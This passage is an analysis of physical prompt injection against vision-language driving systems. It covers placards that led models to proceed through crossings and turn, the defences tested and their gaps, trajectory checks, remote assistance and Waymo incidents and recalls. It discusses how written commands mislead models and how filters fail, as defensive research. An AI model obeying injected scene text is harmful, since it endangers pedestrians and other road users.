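Some developers describe the model as an adviser. Plus (2025), which develops driverless lorries, uses one to interpret ambiguous scenes and suggest a response, such as slowing down or shifting lanes. One of its examples is a construction worker waving vehicles into a lane normally meant for oncoming traffic. Kodiak reports in *LLMs Take the Wheel* that it has also integrated vision-language models into its driving system.

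Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the model provides high-level "hints" in unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. The model is too slow for real-time control and lacks enough spatial awareness on its own, so a faster system combines the sensor data and handles immediate reactions.

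A hint from the language model can still affect where the car goes. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the language model and the faster system both feed the component that generates the car's trajectories. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. It might also do this in response to a false written warning, though Waymo's descriptions do not show how much the hint affects the trajectory.

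In other designs the language model's reasoning directly shapes the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the original model, gives the order in which it processes a scene:

camera images → the car's recent motion → reasoning in words → trajectory

The model produces its reasoning in words before it produces a path, and each step depends on the earlier ones, so the words influence the path. The model plans about six seconds ahead, responds in 99 milliseconds, and has driven a test vehicle on city streets. NVIDIA also trained it to make its actions match its reasoning, and reports a 37 percent improvement in that consistency. This helps when the reasoning is sound, but if a placard has changed the reasoning, the car would presumably follow the mistake more closely too.

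NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1 for researchers, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's full driving system adds a policy and safety evaluator and conventional driving software. NVIDIA describes the system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as end-to-end AI with a conventional safety system running in parallel. The CLA's driver still has to supervise because the feature is "Level 2++."

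Mobileye also separates fast reactions from slower reasoning. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the fast layer handles steering and braking dozens of times a second. Mobileye's *Compound AI* says the company encodes its core safety principles as structured logic.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands. A Waymo vice president told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet his company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that this standard also favours Waymo, which has a long head start. An end-to-end system need not include a language model, so readers cannot tell from the label "end-to-end" whether written commands could affect it.

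### What an independent check can catch

According to Waymo's 2026 post, its cars have a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. This kind of check would work well against the most alarming CHAI results. Lidar detects a pedestrian regardless of the text on a placard, so the layer could reject a path through the crossing without determining why the model proposed it.

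The CHAI team had picked scenes where a wrong action could cause a collision, which is where such a check is strongest. It would offer less protection against commands that lead to safe-looking manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre after a written command | Collision check | Traffic-law check |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on while people are crossing | Should reject it | Should reject it |
| Entering an empty one-way street the wrong way | May accept it | Should reject it |
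| Turning into a permitted side street | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Stopping on a clear road | May accept it | Depends on the place |

These expectations are based on how the checks work, not on test results. In the third case, someone outside the car has changed its route, even if nobody is hurt. In the last case, the danger comes from the traffic behind the car.

Outsiders also can't easily judge how independent Waymo's checking layer is. The company calls it separate but also AI-based, and its 2025 description says the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for checking them. If a false hint affected both the trajectory and those signals, part of the check could fail too. Legal checks also have gaps, since Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses around the time the company published that description.

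### Could understanding the scene protect the car?

A model that understands context has an advantage over a classifier because, like a driver, it could disregard a stop sign in an advertisement or a motorway speed limit outside a school.

CHAI provides some support for this. In two examples, somebody held up a plain sign with an instruction to proceed while pedestrians were crossing, and GPT-4o correctly decided to stop. Changing the sign's colours but not its wording made the model proceed, so its earlier good judgement was fragile.

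*Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a broader benchmark, SCAM, in which misleading text in images reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percent. The models often followed the text even though they had the whole image as context.

Neither result answers the question about the advertisement. CHAI did not compare its models with a conventional sign classifier, and it tested written commands rather than false traffic signs. A fair experiment would show both kinds of system the same stop signs in posters, on poles and in road workers' hands. It would then count how many false signs each obeyed and how many genuine ones each ignored.

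A designer could try to get the benefit of a language model without giving it control, by using a classifier to detect signs and the language model only to reject those that do not apply. But a misleading placard could then cause the model to reject a genuine stop sign, much as the added sign displaced one in the CHAI test.

### Keeping scene text apart from instructions

The simplest defence is to remove all text from the picture, or tell the model to ignore it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) found that filtering reduced the success rates of both misleading and helpful instructions to zero. A car with this defence would ignore both an attacker's placard and a road worker's notice that the bridge ahead is closed.

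The paper proposes a safeguard meant to keep useful instructions. In image editing and robotic manipulation, it cut the average success rate of misleading instructions to 2.46 percent. The paper also includes a case study of urban driving, but that figure does not come from it. If the same rate held on the road, a misleading placard passed by 500 such cars a day would still mislead about 12 of them. The safeguard also needs three calls to a model. If the calls ran one after another and each took half a second, a car at 30 mph would travel about 20 metres before they finished.

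*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested other defences against commands hidden in images, though again not in driving. A second model first transcribed the text in the image, then either left out anything suspicious or passed on the whole transcript between two notices labelling it as untrusted data. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in three settings.

| Defence | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
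|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Suspicious text left out | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Suspicious text left out, with a warning to the main model | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Telling the main model where the text came from helped more than deleting suspicious parts of the transcript, but these results are optimistic because the attack images were designed against models without defences. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* also warns that transcription can copy a command from the image into the model's text, where it acts as a second injection.

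*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on camera glasses and other wearables, presents a more selective approach called TaCo-Guard. It extracts the text in view, uses a language model to score how suspicious each piece is, and masks only the most suspicious. This is difficult on a road because genuine signs are full of commands, such as "stop", "turn left" and "road closed", that look just like the instructions the filter is supposed to remove.

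A system can also check the plan instead of the text. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that, for one command, printed text misled three models controlling a robot arm in 5.2 to 21.3 percent of trials, and never when the text was absent. One of its defences is to ask the same model, in a fresh conversation, whether the plan follows the operator's command. This suits a robot arm with one clear task, but a passenger's command to a taxi is usually just a destination, and a detour around a fake closure is consistent with it. The second query also includes the image, so the same text could mislead the model again.

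Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication will solve the problem on public streets. A household robot can accept orders from a known family, but a car must respond to road workers and police officers it has never encountered. They argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction fits its surroundings and task.

Limiting what scene text can do could make that judgement easier. A car could let unverified words make it slow down or stop, but never let them cancel a stop sign, authorise a turn or override a pedestrian detection. *Vision and Language* (2026) offers some indirect support for this approach. Of the uses of language it examined, instructions that people wrote as constraints on the planner had the clearest safety benefit, making the car more cautious in uncertain scenes. Unlike a placard, which anyone could put up, those instructions came from a trusted person.

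That limit would have blocked both the command to proceed and the left turn in CHAI, though it would not block a false order to stop. It would also block a road worker's genuine instruction to drive through a red light until something other than the words confirmed it.

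## Fallback without a driver: takeover requests, stopping and remote help

A driverless car that cannot confidently interpret a road worker's notice can stop and request help from a person. This does not fully replace the missing driver, because a driver can step in without being asked, while the car's fallback begins only when the system detects a problem. If the software accepts a forged sign with high confidence, the sign does not trigger a request for help.

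### What starts a takeover or a safe stop

A Level 3 system issues a takeover request when it detects that it is reaching a limit, such as heavy rain. It keeps driving while the person in the driver's seat looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel. When a Level 4 system cannot continue a trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, by itself.

Seven companies described their arrangements to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries, said that if a lorry asks for advice and nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi company, wrote that a car that loses its connection while receiving help moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop. Software can easily detect an unanswered request or a lost connection, but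 a convincing forged sign gives it no such signal that something is wrong.

Even when the software classifies a sign as suspect, a takeover may come too late. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car reaches a sign 50 metres ahead in 2.5 seconds. If the system requests a takeover at that distance and the person needs five seconds to respond, the car will be 50 metres past the sign before the person has control. A Level 3 car therefore has to make the first decision about a sign by itself.

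A human helper can stop only the spoofs that trigger a request for help. If g is the share of spoofs that do so, and h is the share of those requests that the person answers correctly and in time, the person stops a share g × h of all spoofs. If g is 0.2 and h is 0.9, that is 18 percent, and a perfect helper would raise it only to 20 percent. Better cross-checks could raise it much further because they increase g.

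Waymo's letter suggests that its cars may request more context in an ambiguous situation even when they could confidently proceed. But the software must first classify the situation as ambiguous. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. Those signs were genuine, but a successful hiding attack would also keep a car from recognising a sign, so the sign would not prompt a request.

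A passenger may notice the mistake instead. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade describes a May 2026 ride in which the car sped up through a construction zone, past signs and lights. Tesla robotaxi riders can request help and talk to a remote operator. But passengers have no duty to watch the road, and driverless taxis often travel empty.

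### Braking in front of another car

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop when they are unsure or confused. This is sensible if stopping is safe, which depends partly on the traffic behind.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart. The first brakes at 6 m/s² for a false stop sign, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after 1.5 seconds. By then the first car is 9 m/s slower than the second, and the gap has shrunk:

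Remaining gap = 20 − ½ × 6 × 1.5² = 13.25 metres

From this moment both cars slow at the same rate, so the second remains 9 m/s (about 32 km/h) faster and closes the remaining 13.25 m in about 1.5 seconds. They collide about three seconds after the first car began to brake, when the first is moving at roughly 2 m/s and the second at 11 m/s.

If both cars braked equally hard, the second driver would have needed a gap of 30 metres, the distance the car covers during the driver's reaction time. Most people would blame that driver for following too closely, but that doesn't help the passengers in either car.

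The first car can prevent the collision by braking more gently. In the table, the second driver still brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds:

| First car's braking | Distance it needs to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 100 metres | The cars stay at least 16 metres apart |
| 4 m/s² | 50 metres | The cars stay at least 6 metres apart |
| 6 m/s² | 33 metres | The cars collide at 9 m/s |

In this example, a car that detects the false sign from 50 metres away can therefore stop without being hit. If it detects the sign from only 33 metres, it must either stop and be hit or drive past a sign it has classified as a real stop sign.

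### Needless braking on the road

In December 2022, the US regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into hard braking by robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors business. The inquiry was not connected to spoofed signs. It began with three rear-end collisions after Cruise cars braked hard, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM’s Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues*. Those cars had safety drivers aboard.

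By the time it closed the inquiry, NHTSA had 7,632 incident reports, including ten crashes and four injuries but no deaths. Some of the braking must have been justified, so the total is not a count of needless stops. Only about one report in 760 involved a crash, which suggests that drivers behind usually manage to avoid one. But an attacker could choose a place where the traffic behind is faster or closer, and the share of crashes could be much higher there.

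The document for Cruise's 2024 software recall, published by NHTSA, lists several causes of unexpected braking in earlier versions. The software could wrongly predict the path of a road user close behind, or the car's sensors could lose precision because that road user was so near. The software could also respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead, as happens when a car brakes for an object that isn't there. Cruise acknowledged that such braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

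The inquiry also covered driverless Cruise cars that stopped in San Francisco traffic and did not move again. A car that obeys a false stop sign would normally drive on after a few seconds, so the main danger is the braking. A false road-closed notice could keep the car stopped for much longer, especially if it has no other route.

### Stopping in a lane, at a junction and on a railway

A car performing a fallback can look for a suitable place to stop. If it obeys a false stop sign, it stops where the sign indicates without searching for a safe place, because the software treats the stop as ordinary driving.

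A traffic lane can be the right place to stop. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately, when driving on could have injured the child further. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

A car stopped on a high-speed road is a hazard. Waymo has a tool for moving such a car from the lane beside the shoulder onto the shoulder. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, they had never used the tool outside training. As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators may drive a stranded car themselves at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving, which goes beyond remote assistance. Tesla justifies it by the need to move a car from a compromising position without waiting for someone to arrive.

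A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when driverless cars stop at junctions. The traffic lights had actually failed, so this was not a case of spoofing. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymos across the city stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Some blocked junctions and made the gridlock worse. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening.

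The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. A single car waiting for an answer did little harm, but many of them added to the congestion on streets that emergency vehicles also needed.

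Stopping on a railway crossing is worse still. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that a Waymo backed through the crossing gates of a San Diego trolley line on 16 November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* dates the incident to 17 November and describes a bystander's video. In it, the car stands on the tracks with the barrier down, then reverses out as a train approaches. The car had apparently made a wrong turn. The transit agency is investigating, and neither report mentions a spoofed sign.

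If that account is right, the car's best action was to break through the barrier. Staying put, the conventional safe stop, could have killed people.

| Where the car stops | Main danger | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Lane of a slow street | A mild rear-end collision | Move to the kerb |
| Lane of a fast road | A severe rear-end collision | Continue to a shoulder or an exit |
| Junction | Collisions with crossing traffic, and blocked emergency vehicles | Clear the junction, then stop |
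| Railway crossing | A collision with a train | Leave the tracks at once |

The assumption that stopping is safe holds only in some places, and only if the car brakes gently enough for the traffic behind. The same reasoning could apply to stop signs, so that a car never stops on railway tracks because of a sign. That would prevent the worst outcome even if the car can't tell whether the sign is genuine.

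### What a remote assistant sees and may authorise

At Waymo, a request for help goes to an available person from a general pool, who answers it and then returns to the pool. A remote assistant does not watch a particular car for mistakes.

Most of what the remote assistant sees comes from the car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff can "see what the ADS [automated driving system] sees", along with the system's planned actions. Motional's cars send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and the company's staff can access the outside cameras and sensors.

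The assistant is therefore an independent mind working from the same evidence. Against some spoofs that is enough, but against others it is worse than having a driver in the car. The table gives expectations, not test results:

| Spoof | Attentive driver in the car | Remote assistant using the car's cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign projected onto a hedge | Recognises the projection | Probably recognises it too |
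| Infrared pattern over a real sign | Sees only the real sign | May see the altered sign |
| Half-second flash | Probably misses it | Sees nothing, unless the pictures are replayed |
| Forged plate on a pole | Probably believes it | Probably believes it |

A human check loses its usual advantage against infrared spoofing, because the remote assistant looks at the camera's picture, where the false digit may be as readable to a person as to the software.

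To judge whether a convincing sign is genuine, a remote assistant needs information from outside the car, such as the road authority's list of closures or pictures that other cars took the day before. With that information, the assistant could cross-check the car's reading of the sign. The letters to Senator Markey describe the view from the car in some detail, but no procedure for authenticating a sign.

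At most of the companies, the remote assistant can only answer questions, approve a plan or suggest a path. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, says its assistants can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The vehicle's software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo and Nuro also say their software rejects unsafe advice.

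This protects the car well against a suggestion to drive into a cyclist, because its sensors can detect the cyclist. Advice about what a sign means is harder for the car to check, because it asked for help when it was unsure of the meaning. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus on a remote assistant's wrong advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

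The empty Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it should have stayed stopped. Instead, it asked for help, and the wrong answer led it to commit a violation. These findings are preliminary, and one wrong answer can't establish how often assistants make mistakes, but it shows that h is less than 1 even for a large vehicle in clear daylight.

### Delay and staffing

The connection causes little delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Most of the wait comes from assigning the request to a person, who then has to read and answer it. The whole process, including transmission, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

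Remote assistance can help a stopped car decide whether to move, but it will rarely prevent a car from braking for a false sign, because a car at 20 m/s covers five metres in 250 milliseconds and 100 metres in five seconds. Waymo says that requests for assistance are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before a person answers. A car may therefore request help with a spoofed sign and then accept the sign as real without any human having looked at it.

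According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be ample on a normal day, since each request takes little time and most cars need no help at any given moment.

Seventy assistants can fall behind when many cars ask for help at once. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute. When 50 cars ask at the same time, each gets an assistant immediately, but when 1,000 ask, the last waits about seven minutes. These times are hypothetical, but the San Francisco power cut produced this kind of backlog. A spoof that stopped many cars could do the same, and the queue would also delay help for cars with unrelated problems.

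Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate how much spare capacity the remote staff have. Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that a fully driverless vehicle needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a backup driver. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, had already published a commentary urging Waymo to be much more forthcoming about its incidents.

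After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests for remote help, and the cars had already handled thousands of such junctions. But fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. For spoofed signs, it would be better to reduce requests about ordinary situations and keep those about signs that conflict with other evidence.

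### When many cars make the same mistake

Drivers respond to a forged sign in different ways because some know the road, some are looking elsewhere, and some copy the car in front. Responses vary much less among cars that run the same software version.

Suppose 100 human drivers pass a forged sign and each has an independent 10 percent chance of obeying it. On average ten will obey, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than 1 in 1,000. If 100 identical cars pass instead, and there is a 10 percent chance that their software accepts the sign, the average is still ten. But either none of the cars obey or all 100 do, so the chance that more than 20 obey is 10 percent. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, which matters to the people who have to clear the junction.

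Real cars fall between these extremes. They pass the sign at different angles and in different light, and even McAfee's one Tesla misread the sign with the same strip of tape in only 58 percent of runs. Human errors are not fully independent either. In Austin, several other drivers also passed the school bus, one directly behind the Waymo.

Waymo's problems with construction zones show that errors can cluster, and that one confusing place can mislead several cars in the same fleet. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove past traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Quartz (2026). Three more entered the same closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The closures and cones were genuine, so none of this was sign spoofing.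 The reports also don't include how many human drivers made the same mistake, so they don't show that the cars did worse.

### Can the fleet correct itself faster than drivers can?

Operators can fairly reply that a fleet also shares its corrections. Once one car or employee identifies a false sign, the company can mark it on the map and warn every other car within minutes. Human drivers cannot do this. A car with a map could have automatically reported the fallen stop sign in Hillsborough County, which none of the witnesses who noticed it had reported.

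How much this helps depends on the time until the correction arrives:

Mistakes = n × s × T

Here n is the number of vehicles that pass the sign per hour, s is the share that obey it, and T is the number of hours until someone removes the sign or corrects the vehicles. Suppose 20 human drivers an hour pass a crude forgery, 5 percent obey it, and the road authority takes ten days to remove it, which results in 240 mistakes. If 20 driverless cars an hour pass the same sign and 90 percent obey it, they reach 240 mistakes in a little over 13 hours. The fleet makes fewer mistakes than the human drivers only if its operator corrects the cars before then.

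When a forged sign also deceives 90 percent of human drivers, the fleet does better than human drivers if its correction arrives before the road authority does. Fleet-wide correction is therefore most useful against a convincing fake plate on a pole, which most other safeguards miss. It is of little use against a sign projected for half a second, which disappears before anyone can correct the map and may appear somewhere else the next day.

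A car that confidently obeys a false sign does not request help, so the operator still has to learn that the sign is false from a map conflict, a passenger, the police or an engineer who reviews the records. The correction also needs protection, because if an attacker persuaded the operator that a genuine stop sign was false, every car would receive the error.

Correcting one sign is also much easier than correcting how the software responds to a whole class of signs. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that after Waymo said it had updated its software for school buses, the Austin school district counted five more incidents in the same month. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations.

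The construction-zone errors also returned after Waymo restricted freeway driving in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. On 11 November, after more incidents that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the corrective action taken after May. Waymo replied that the recent freeway encounters had caused no collisions or injuries.

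On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

In the meantime Waymo took its service off freeways throughout the United States. An operator can withdraw a whole fleet from a type of road before its engineers understand the fault, which no authority could easily do with human drivers. Withdrawal would limit the harm from spoofed signs while engineers looked for a remedy, but it would also allow someone to shut down a transport service with a few forged signs.
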